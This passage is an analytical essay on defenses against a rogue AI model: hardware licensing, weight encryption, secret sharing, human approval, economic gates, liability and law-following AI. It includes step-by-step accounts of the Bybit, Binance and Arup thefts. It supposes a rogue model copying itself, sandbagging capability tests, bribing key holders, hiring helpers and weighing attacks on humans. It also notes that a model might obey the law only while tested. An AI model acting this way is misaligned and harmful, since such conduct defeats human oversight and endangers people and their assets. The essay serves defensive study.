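Supporters now hope to pass the bill as part of the annual defense legislation. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip restrictions that committee members want in that legislation, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### A rogue model on legitimate chips

Export controls are meant to keep chips from people who shouldn't have them. A location check would not catch a model that goes rogue inside its developer's own data center, because the developer bought the chips legally and keeps them where it said it would. If the model copies itself to rented cloud servers, those chips pass the check too, and the cloud company would have to notice that something was wrong with the customer.

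An expiring chip license could stop a rogue model if people had to approve each renewal and the model couldn't sign one itself. Developers can usually cut the power instead, which is faster and simpler. A license would help most when the model had spread to many sites, or when an operator couldn't or wouldn't shut it down. The chips would keep working until the license ran out, so a weekly license could leave the model running for up to a week.

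Another FlexHEG feature, which looks more useful, could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the device and let only specified devices decrypt them. A rogue model could still copy its weights to another data center, but the copy wouldn't run there. This works only if the hardware keeps its keys secret, and current enclaves have sometimes failed to do so.

FlexHEG devices could also test a model's abilities during training and halt the training if those abilities passed a limit. Petrie and colleagues concede that they don't know of a solution for making such tests reliable when developers train a model to underperform, and a rogue model might underperform on purpose. Chips also can't distinguish a model that searches for software flaws to repair them from one that searches for flaws to exploit.

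None of these controls would constrain a rogue model whose weights had already leaked unencrypted, since it could run on 16 older chips that lack them. Such chips will remain useful for running models long after they are too slow to train the largest ones.

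## Shared keys, human approvals and identity checks

A rogue model running on 16 chips that nobody controls could write code and send messages. For most larger plans, it would also need money, goods or access to other people's systems, and the owners can withhold these until several parties consent.

Some of these defenses only check for consent, and an attacker may find a way around the check. Others withhold something the action needs. For example, a thief who steals an encrypted file can't read it without the key, and if several people each hold part of the key, the thief needs the parts held by several of them.

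### Splitting a secret

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key. For example, a company might want any two of its three directors to be able to recover the secret code 7. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so the code could be any number from 0 to 10.

1. A dealer picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and writes the formula 7 + 3x.
2. Putting in x = 1, 2 and 3 gives 10, 13 and 16, which leave 10, 2 and 5. Each director gets one of these shares, and the dealer destroys the formula.
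3. The second and third directors meet. Their shares differ by 5 − 2 = 3, so the formula rises by 3 at each step. Going back two steps from the second share gives 2 − 6 = −4, and adding 11 gives the code, 7.
4. The second director alone knows only the share 2. The code could be 7 if the random number was 3, but it could be 0 if the random number was 1, or 1 if it was 6. Each of the 11 codes fits exactly one random number, and all were equally likely, so one share reveals nothing.

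Keeping only remainders matters because the second director would otherwise hold 13 and could work out that the code was an odd number no greater than 13.

It takes two points to fix a straight line. To require three directors, the dealer adds an x² term, which produces a curve that takes three points to fix. Real systems replace 11 with a prime number hundreds of bits long. Like the one-time pad, the method doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so someone with only one share learns nothing about the secret, however skilled they are at mathematics.

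The directors can also refresh their shares without revealing the code. Adding 5x to the formula changes the shares to 4, 1 and 9, but the code is still 7. A thief who stole the first director's old share, 10, and the second director's new one, 1, would calculate the wrong code, 8. An attacker therefore has to collect enough shares between one refresh and the next.

### Signing without assembling the key

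The code is vulnerable when the directors put it back together, because malware on the computer they use can copy it. A threshold signature avoids this by letting the directors sign a document jointly while each share of the code stays on its own device.

In some signature schemes, the main step multiplies the private key by a public number calculated from the document. If the key is 7 and the public number is 4, the product is 28, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. Two directors can get the same result without either of them seeing the key. The second director multiplies the share 2 by 4 and then by 3, which leaves a remainder of 2. The third multiplies the share 5 by 4 and then by −2, which leaves 4. The two remainders add up to 6. The multipliers 3 and −2 depend only on which two directors take part.

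Real schemes also mix in random numbers, because otherwise anyone who saw the second director's result could work backwards to the share. The finished signature looks like any other and is only as strong as the underlying signature mathematics.

A simpler alternative gives each person a separate key and has the receiving system count complete signatures. Many cryptocurrency wallets work this way.

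### Keys that stay inside a device

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and signs with it internally. A hardware wallet is a handheld version with a small screen. An attacker who takes over the computer connected to the device can request signatures but can't copy the key, so the attacker can't get any more signatures once staff disconnect the computer.

The device itself can have flaws. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the firmware of its Coldcard wallet, but the tools missed a flaw in how two components interacted, and attackers used it to steal over $100 million in bitcoin, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026).

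A signing module protects its key from theft, but even a flawless one will sign a malicious request if it comes from an authorized system.

### Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The US military's two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present for any access to a nuclear weapon. In a Minuteman missile launch center, the two crew members compare a launch order with a sealed code and must agree that the order is valid. The code is kept in a safe with two locks, and each crew member can open only one of them. They then turn two launch keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

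The two-person rule guards against one disloyal or mistaken person, but both crew members could be deceived or could conspire. A permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon, reduces that risk because the people beside the weapon don't have the code. Early versions were little more than locks in the firing circuit. In some later versions, the weapon stores its firing settings in encrypted form, so a thief who removes the lock still lacks the information needed for a proper detonation.

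Such a lock gives little protection if its code is easy to guess. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros. The Air Force denies this.

### Gates in the economy

Banks, registries and suppliers also refuse service to anyone who doesn't meet their conditions. Most designed their checks to stop human criminals, so the checks vary in how well they would stop software.

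| Gate | What it checks | Could software pass it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | That the applicant is a real person, or a company with named owners | Sometimes online, with a stolen identity and a faked face; not in a branch |
| Company registration | Mostly that the form is complete; some registries also verify directors' identities | Often, where nobody verifies the names |
| Licensed supplier | That the buyer has a license, for explosives or controlled drugs, for example | Only with a stolen or forged license, and somebody must take delivery |
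| DNA synthesis order | Whether the sequence resembles a known pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it | It can place the order, but somebody must receive the DNA |
| Waiting period | Nothing; it gives people time to object | Yes, if nobody looks |
| In-person signing | That a face matches an identity document | No, but a hired person could |

DNA screening depends on how well suppliers apply it. In a test made public in 2024, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Screening programs compare sequences with a list, so attackers who can design unfamiliar sequences can more easily evade them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI-redesigned toxins had got past several such programs. Updated versions caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

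The bigger gap is that these gates check who owns an account, not who or what is using it. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, now lets AI agents trade on customers' accounts, with no loss limits except those the customer sets (OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss* (2026)). A rogue model that took over such an agent would be trading on an account that had already passed its identity check.

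Cryptocurrency also offers a way around the bank. Anyone can create a wallet by generating a random number, without an identity check. The check comes later, when the owner wants to turn the money into something that only a bank or a licensed business provides. But the model could pay people who accept cryptocurrency directly, including people willing to open a bank account for the model.

### Bybit: three valid signatures on a false transaction

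On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. The money was in a cold wallet, meaning one whose keys stay off the internet, and moving it required signatures from at least three people. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct how the thieves got them:

1. The attackers compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the outside service whose web page Bybit used to prepare transactions.
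2. They altered the code behind the page. It worked normally for everyone else, but it changed any transaction from Bybit's cold wallet.
3. A Bybit signer opened what looked like a routine transfer. The code sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet for signature, then put the original details back on the page, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
4. With three signatures in hand, the attackers submitted the real transaction. It replaced the program that governed the wallet with their own, which let them empty it.

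The display failed for all three signers at once because they relied on the same web page. Requiring five signatures would not have helped if all five people had used that page. Every signature was genuine, and nobody broke the cryptography or extracted a key.

The screens of the signers' hardware wallets would have shown different details from the web page, but raw transaction data is hard to interpret there, according to BlockSec, a blockchain security company. The most telling change was in one field, which went from 0 to 1 and let outside code rewrite the wallet. Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had legitimately signed a similar-looking transaction a month earlier, so even a careful signer might have approved the malicious one.

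### Binance: a signing service that obeyed the wrong people

The Binance theft of October 29, 2026, was over four times as large, at $6.3 billion. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies involvement. Binance traced the attack to June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with, according to Constantin (2026), *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.

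In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, including a video call with someone posing as the chief executive of a fake company, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 the attackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to run a script against the service that signs wallet transactions.

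The money was in hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that one of these wallets had sent 18.9 million transactions. People could not approve each one, so Binance's systems signed them automatically.

That wallet held 64 assets, and emptying it with ordinary payments would have taken 64 signatures. The attackers instead used an Ethereum feature by which a signed message can give a program control of a wallet. The message must include the number of the wallet's next transaction, which kept changing as customers withdrew money, so the attackers had the service sign fifty messages with consecutive numbers. One matched, and a single transaction then moved about $2.53 billion.

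Azuma (2026), in *币安60亿美元惊天窃案流程全复盘*, takes the fifty notes as proof that the attackers never had the key, because a thief with the key wouldn't need to guess. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the number on such a busy wallet would keep changing, and even a thief with the key might have to guess it. But Binance's finding that the script ran against the signing service also suggests that the attackers didn't have the key. Apparently the keys were not stolen, and the failure was in the engineers' computers and in a service that trusted them.

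Binance was also slow to stop the theft. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), Binance had to devise new procedures to revoke the attackers' permissions, and the last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets were eventually frozen. Companies that issue some digital currencies can freeze them, but nobody can freeze bitcoin.

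### A video call with fake colleagues

In early 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's UK-based chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but stopped worrying after joining a video call with people who appeared to be the officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25 million.

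Hong Kong police said the fraudsters made the imitations from existing recordings, and that the figures on the call mostly gave instructions rather than conversing. A model that can hold a conversation in a familiar voice would be more convincing. A second approver would have helped only if that person had not relied on the same call.

| Case | What failed | What held |
|---|---|---|
| Coldcard | The device's firmware | The signature mathematics |
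| Bybit | The web page, then the signers' ability to read their own devices | The mathematics and the keys |
| Binance | Engineers' computers, and a service that signed what they sent | The mathematics and, apparently, the keys |
| Arup | One person's judgment of a video call | The bank's systems, which carried out valid instructions |

### Remedies

Each approver should see the transaction on a device that decodes it without relying on the web page. But the Ethereum standard for readable signing requests could not decode the operation nested inside Bybit's transaction, so Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet that can only make payments. A device would then only have to show an amount and a recipient. Ideally, the approvers' devices would come from different makers, so that one compromised supplier couldn't deceive them all.

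Employees can verify a payment request with a call-back. They hang up and phone the requester on a number already on file, never one supplied in the message. An Arup employee who did this would have reached the real financial officer. Imitating the officer's voice isn't enough to defeat this check, but an attacker who also controls the phone network or the officer's phone could answer the call.

Spending limits cap the loss when deception succeeds. If Binance's signing hardware had been limited to releasing $100 million an hour, four hours of theft would have cost about $400 million, roughly 6% of the actual loss. Customers would sometimes have had to wait longer for their money, which is presumably why exchanges dislike tight limits.

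But a limit that only adds up payments would have missed the decisive step in both thefts. Bybit's signers approved a transaction with a value of zero, and Binance's fifty notes were not payments, but each transferred control of the wallet. The signing device has to refuse requests to transfer control or send them to several people for approval. Raising the limit should need the same approval, since an attacker would otherwise raise it first.

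A delay between approving a transaction and carrying it out gives someone time to cancel it. A one-day wait before any change to the program governing Bybit's wallet would have caused almost no disruption, because such changes are rare. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 extra hours. A delay only helps if someone checks the pending transaction through a channel the attacker doesn't control and can stop it.

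### Can the approvers be persuaded?

The main objection to all these defenses is that people hold the keys, and people can be fooled, bribed or frightened. The mathematics of Shamir's secret sharing doesn't weaken as attackers improve, but the people who hold the shares might become less able to resist them. If so, the security of these defenses still depends on the attacker's skill.

Suppose any three of five people can approve an action, and an attacker has a 5% chance of persuading each of them, independently. The chance of persuading at least three is about 0.1%, compared with 5% if one person controlled approval. If the attacker's chance with each person rises to 80%, the chance of persuading at least three rises to 94%. Under these assumptions, sharing control is safer than relying on one person only when the attacker's chance with each person is below 50%.

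If anyone who refuses also raises an alarm that freezes the key, the attacker has to succeed with the first three people in a row. Even with an 80% chance of success with each person, this happens only 51% of the time, compared with 94% without the alarm. That is still a poor defense, but staff who report strange requests may matter more than the number of signatures required.

How well human approval works also depends on what the attacker can say to the approvers. A persuasive model has little chance to sway an approver who only checks a payment's amount and recipient against a contract on file, but much more if the approver discusses the reasons for the payment over email. The people beside a nuclear weapon locked with a code can't be talked into arming it, because they don't know the code. An attacker would have to find and persuade someone who does, without being noticed.

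The objection therefore seems right about approvals that rest on someone's impression of a message, a voice or a face, and the attackers who defrauded Arup exploited one without superhuman skill. It is weaker where approvers work from separate information and can't override the limits themselves. Bribery is still a problem there, since a bribed holder of a key share knows what the signature will do. A model with stolen cryptocurrency could offer a large sum, so the shares should go to people who don't all work for the same employer or live in the same country.

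Stopping something should require fewer people than starting it. If three signatures are required to release a model's weights, one should be enough to block the release. An attacker who persuades one signer can then delay the release, but the others can usually lift the block.

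## Liability and deterrence for AI agents that own nothing

The risk of prison gives people a reason not to sell a key share to a rogue AI, but the AI offering the bribe can't be imprisoned and may own nothing that a court could take. The law may still restrain it by threatening something it wants to keep or by acting on the people and companies it depends on.

### When a penalty deters

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. A person commits an offense, on this account, when it promises more than the same time and money would bring in some other activity. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, a penalty deters when

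p × f > g,

where p is the probability of punishment, f is the size of the punishment in money, and g is the gain from the offense.

Suppose an AI agent could steal $10 million and has a 50% chance of being caught. To deter the theft, the penalty must exceed $20 million, so that the expected penalty is larger than the gain. The $20 million includes any stolen money a court takes back, so recovering the $10 million alone is not enough. If the chance of being caught falls to 10%, the penalty must exceed $100 million.

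Becker also converts other punishments into money, valuing a prison term by the prisoner's lost earnings and lost freedom. Since catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine is nearly free, a government could in theory deter crime by catching very few offenders and fining them enormously, provided they can pay.

Lawyers call someone who can't pay a judgment "judgment-proof." *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 and will act as if it were $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. In the formula, f can't exceed what the offender has.

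For an agent that owns nothing, the penalty f is zero, so the expected penalty p × f is zero at any probability p of being caught. If the agent's only asset is the $10 million it stole, a 50% chance of being caught and losing it still leaves an average profit of $5 million. Even a 99% chance leaves an average profit of $100,000.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish offenders who can't pay from offenders who can't be caught. Better detective work helps only with the second problem, and a rogue AI could easily pose both.

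### What could count as a penalty for software

A court could punish software without fining it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) cites earlier proposals to disable an AI agent, ban it from paid work for a period, cancel its registration or confiscate its assets. Any of these would deter an AI if the prospect changed its behavior, whether or not it felt fear. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal while switched off.

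Copying weakens the threat of deletion. Suppose 20 copies of a rogue AI share one goal. If the police delete one copy, the other 19 carry on and can start a replacement. A copy that values the shared goal above its own survival would accept deletion if its crime helped the others enough. The threat therefore has to cover all the copies, but if investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each one, they will find all 20 only 12% of the time.

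A copyable system would have more reason to care about some other losses. Running a copy takes much more hardware than storing one, so seizing the 16 chips that a large model runs on would be a greater loss than deleting a file. Copies may also share a bank account or a cloud account, and closing it would affect them all. A particular copy might value its own continuation or the memories it has built up. Nobody can say in advance which of these a rogue AI would care about, since its aims are by definition not the ones its developers authorized.

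The threat of shutdown may also fail to deter an AI that wants to avoid it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that an AI whose goals differ from its owner's already expects the owner to retrain or replace it. If it expects to be shut down anyway, threatening to shut it down for a crime gives it no extra reason to obey the law, just as a thief who already faces execution has no extra reason to spare a witness.

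Shutting down a criminal AI is still worthwhile, because a copy that isn't running can't steal. This is incapacitation, and it works whatever the AI wants. Deterrence works only by influencing the AI's choices, so how well a law deters an AI depends on the goals the AI acquired in training, even though the law contains no trained model.

### Making people and companies pay

If a fine would have no effect on an AI agent, a court can fine someone else. O'Keefe and colleagues list four groups who could owe a legal duty: those who develop an AI agent, possess it, deploy it for others, or use it. The law could require them to take reasonable care, or it could hold them strictly liable, meaning they pay for harm however careful they were. Some scholars would hold whoever an AI agent works for liable for its wrongs, as employers are for their employees' wrongs.

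Companies have more to lose than software does, but they can be judgment-proof too. Suppose a start-up worth $200 million has a model that could cause $1 billion of damage, and a $3 million safeguard would cut the chance of that damage from 2% to 1%. The safeguard prevents $10 million of damage on average, so it is well worth its cost. But the start-up can't lose more than $200 million. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the start-up only 1% of that, or $2 million, so the start-up has no financial reason to buy it.

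Under a negligence rule, the start-up pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would expect a careful company to have the safeguard, buying it removes the start-up's entire expected liability of $4 million (2% of $200 million), so the start-up buys it. Shavell shows that when defendants are short of money, negligence rules generally give them a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. However, a court has to judge what a careful AI developer would have done, which is hard in a field this new.

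Another remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer that can see whether the start-up has the safeguard would charge about $20 million without it and $10 million with it, so the start-up would spend the $3 million. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way, and the company has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets avoids this problem, but it excludes companies that could pay for the average harm they cause, though not the worst case.

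Insurers would probably find it easier to check an air gap or a spending limit than a model's intentions. Compulsory insurance could therefore push companies toward defenses that do not depend on AI models, even if regulators did not require them.

No insurer could pay for the worst disasters, and some of them might leave no court to order payment. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases to make up for this. A developer whose model caused minor harm would also pay for having risked a larger disaster.

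Existing law already makes it somewhat easier to hold companies liable for harm their AI causes. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a company's model broke into a California firm's computers during a test, as Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in 2026, the company couldn't use that defense. It could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, and the victim would still have to prove the rest of the case.

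In the European Union, a new product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if they weren't negligent. In some circumstances, a court can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, so a bank that lost $10 million to a rogue agent couldn't use the directive. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service. This defense could protect a developer whose model escaped before release.

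In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier to show that someone's fault in handling an AI had led to harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims therefore depend on each country's own rules.

If a model of unknown origin has copied itself to rented servers, its victims have no one to sue unless investigators can trace it to its developer. Even then, the victims must prove that careless security let it out. Tracing is harder if the model descends from an open one that many people have modified. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that lawless behavior by AI agents may be hard to detect and its cause hard to prove.

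Fining a developer after its AI escapes doesn't affect the AI. Liability therefore helps mainly by giving the developer a reason to prevent the escape.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose that the law let capable AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. The purpose is to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace with people. Salib and Goldstein don't argue that AI systems are conscious or deserve these rights.

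They begin with a game between humans and a misaligned AI in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters. Each pair lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

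A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the winner of a war would leave nobody to enforce it. According to Salib and Goldstein, a right not to be deleted wouldn't help on its own either. It only transfers value from humans to the AI, so the AI would expect humans to withdraw it later.

Both sides gain from ordinary trade. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Courts can enforce contracts this small, but only if the AI can sue and keep what it earns. Under present law, the AI's owner could take everything.

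Becker's account supports part of this, since it implies that better lawful earnings reduce crime. Rights would also let courts match the penalty to the offense, by fining an AI a little for a small offense and a lot for a serious one, or by barring it from a trade. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as not buying weapons and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. Because an AI could violate these duties without doing immediate harm, Salib and Goldstein would base the fine on how much the violation helped the AI gain power.

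The model leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades, but this isn't true if the discount is large enough. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than attacking yields. The discount has to be below 0.06% per trade for trading to be the better choice.

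With one trade a day, an AI would do better to attack if it thought the chance that humans would replace it or withdraw its rights was more than about 20% a year. The payoffs are invented, so that figure shouldn't be taken literally, and it would be higher if trades grew more valuable over time. But the AI would have to trust humans for many years, and AI companies now replace their models every few months.

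Salib and Goldstein acknowledge other limits. Mutual attack remains a stable outcome even with trade, because neither side wants to be the only one not attacking. Trade also stops protecting people if they no longer have anything that an AI wants to buy. And the AI could spend its earnings on becoming powerful enough to win a war with few losses. They reply that an AI strong enough to threaten humans would attack anyway if it had no rights, so granting rights can at worst delay the conflict, though they concede that a later war might do more harm.

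That reply assumes that nothing else restrains the AI. If an AI is dangerous only once it has money and computers, then barriers that keep these from it reduce the danger, and property rights would partly undo that protection. Salib and Goldstein expect such an AI to get resources anyway, by persuading people or copying itself to outside computers. The appeal of their proposal therefore depends largely on how well the barriers hold.

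The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Elsewhere, the law generally treats an AI system as somebody's property.

There may be a way around such laws. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the mid-2010s that a person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that the company will do whatever a particular program decides, and then leave. The company would have no members, but it could still own property and sign contracts under the program's control. But many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern's argument relies on founders' freedom to write their own rules, and a court might well reject it.

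A rogue AI hardly needs this kind of company, since it could pay someone to run an ordinary one for it. Either kind would at least have assets a court could seize and a registration a state could cancel.

The Salib and Goldstein proposal doesn't need a human owner, an advantage over liability when a rogue AI's origin is unknown, but it does need a way to identify the AI. One copy could register, trade honestly and pay its taxes while a hidden copy steals, and fines would reach only the registered copy's account. The law could hold all copies responsible for each other, but someone would then have to prove that the thief was a copy. The AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) includes the question of what should count as one AI. An AI that can steal billions undetected also has less reason to register, although lawful income would still appeal to one that expected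 to be caught.

### Building AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the person they work for tells them to. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman". Like the "bad man" that the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described, it weighs the penalties for breaking the law against the benefits and obeys only when the penalty is likely and large enough, as in Becker's formula. A law-following AI would treat the law as binding, so it would obey without the threat of a penalty.

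AI agents can be compared with companies in how the law might treat them. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law, and hold directors responsible for violations they deliberately cause. So the law shapes how a company works from the start as well as punishing it for violations.

Earlier writers imagined programmers translating statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can read laws and reason about them directly. They prefer the law to a developer's own ethical values because voters have some say in it, people mostly agree on its sources, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

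The law would place duties on the AI without making it a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) looks to Spanish law for a precedent. A harder problem is that many crimes require intent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could ask whether a reasonable person who knew what the AI knew would have expected the harm, or that legislators could write a separate criminal code for AI.

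For enforcement, they favor testing agents before deployment, above all in government jobs where an agent could help imprison people or hack computers. An agent that scored too low would not be deployed. They are less sure what to require of private companies, and might begin by making developers disclose how reliably their agents follow the law. In August 2025 more than forty scholars met to work on the open questions, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their discussions without claiming a consensus.

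Designing AI agents to follow the law would help most against people who use obedient agents to commit crimes. It also avoids the judgment-proof problem, since an agent that won't steal doesn't have to be deterred by the threat of losing assets. It works even if nobody knows who owns the agent, as long as the agent remains disposed to follow the law.

Law-following AI is a learned defense, because the disposition to obey the law comes from training. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that today's training methods give no strong guarantee that advanced agents will behave as intended. A rogue AI is a system in which such training has already failed or someone has removed it. Testing can't fully solve this, because a model might obey the law only while it is being tested. And if several developers use similar training methods, a trick that gets one company's agent to break the law may also work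 on the others' agents.

### The people a rogue AI needs

The law can deter a rogue AI's human and corporate helpers more easily than it can deter the AI itself. The AI would need someone to rent it servers, open a bank account, accept equipment deliveries or ignore signs of what it was doing. These helpers can lose their homes, savings, licenses and reputations, and they can go to prison.

Suppose a rogue AI offers someone $100,000 to keep a server in a spare room. If the helper has a 20% chance of being convicted and would consider the punishment equivalent to losing $1 million, the expected cost is $200,000, so the offer is too low. If the government also pays $500,000 to anyone who reports such an offer, the AI has to offer more than $700,000. With $10 million to spend, it could hire 100 helpers if $100,000 each were enough, but only 14 at the higher price, and every offer would risk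 exposing it.

These numbers are invented, and a rich enough AI could still pay. Threats of prison also don't deter people who help unknowingly, such as an engineer tricked into installing malware. In those cases, the useful rules make companies liable if they fail to check their customers and secure their systems. A cloud provider is a good target for such a rule because it has assets, an address and thousands of customers to lose. But if the liability is too strict, the provider may turn away small customers or monitor everyone closely.

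The law can also undo an AI's arrangements without punishing anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a person tricked into a contract can cancel it. And where the law treats an AI as property, the AI can't sue a partner who takes its money and does nothing. Salib and Goldstein see this as part of the problem, because it leaves an AI with no peaceful way to get what it wants. But it helps contain an AI that has already gone rogue, because the AI can't rely on courts to stop its helpers from cheating it.

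None of this deters helpers whom courts can't reach. A government that wanted a rogue AI's help could shelter it, and criminals in countries with weak courts would face little risk of punishment.

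## AI-written code, specifications and audits inside these defenses

A cloud provider that fears liability may buy more policy engines, proofs and security audits. AI models now help produce all three, so flaws that models share can get into defenses that contain no model.

### How much models write and review

Nobody has measured how much security software is written by AI, so the available figures cover code in general. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 1,149 software professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports both figures and notes that they measure different things. On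 GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, AI agents drafted more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

Human reviewers have struggled to keep up with AI output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after firms adopted AI agents. Reviewers have also fallen behind on security findings. By May 22, 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, and outside firms had checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 91%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. If the rest were equally reliable, about 19,000 real flaws were still awaiting review outside Anthropic.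 The news site Forkast reports that a model took a week to find an attack on AES and that people then needed nearly a month to verify it.

Companies therefore have a strong reason to let models do the reviewing too, but the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it may make the same mistakes. Invented package names are a well-studied example. Most programs use packages, ready-made pieces of code from public libraries, and models sometimes recommend one that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and put malware there. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found that about 20% of the recommended packages didn't exist. When they repeated a set of prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time.

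Most of the invented package names came from only one model, so a model from another company would probably catch many of them in review, though a second copy of the same model might not. A list of approved packages would catch them all without using a model.

AI models also help design chips. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve agent had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had put the change into an upcoming AI chip. The engineers could verify that the new circuit gave the same results as the old one, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's judgment.

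The table gives a rough picture of how far each kind of defense now depends on models.

| Defense | Work that models do | Check that needs no model |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valves, relays, air gaps | Little on the parts that protect | Pressure tests, and searches for stray cables |
| Proved software | Most of the proof in the largest recent projects, and sometimes the specification | A proof checker, but only for the proof |
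| Ciphers | A growing share of the search for attacks | Mathematicians, slowly |
| Chips and firmware | Some circuit changes, and searches for flaws | Tools that compare circuits, and laboratory tests |
| Policy engines and signing services | Probably much of the code, as in other software | Human review and ordinary tests |

### What a proof checker removes

Machine-checked proof limits this dependence on AI the most, because nobody has to trust the proof's author. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used two AI systems to help prove properties of cryptographic code, and Lean's kernel rechecked every proof.

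The checker also makes it reasonable to let a model work alone. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a 7,800-line proof about one step of a compiler in about four days. Its author wrote none of the proof code and sometimes left the model unattended for hours. A comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand.

But the checker only confirms that a proof establishes a particular statement. People still have to decide whether it is the right statement.

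### Definitions that people still have to read

Rahul Dalal, of the cryptography company Succinct, used Claude to check thirty pages of unreviewed mathematics behind a method for keeping data private. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the work took one to two times as long as writing the original paper, while such projects often take ten times as long. The check also showed that the privacy guarantee was slightly weaker than the original paper had claimed.

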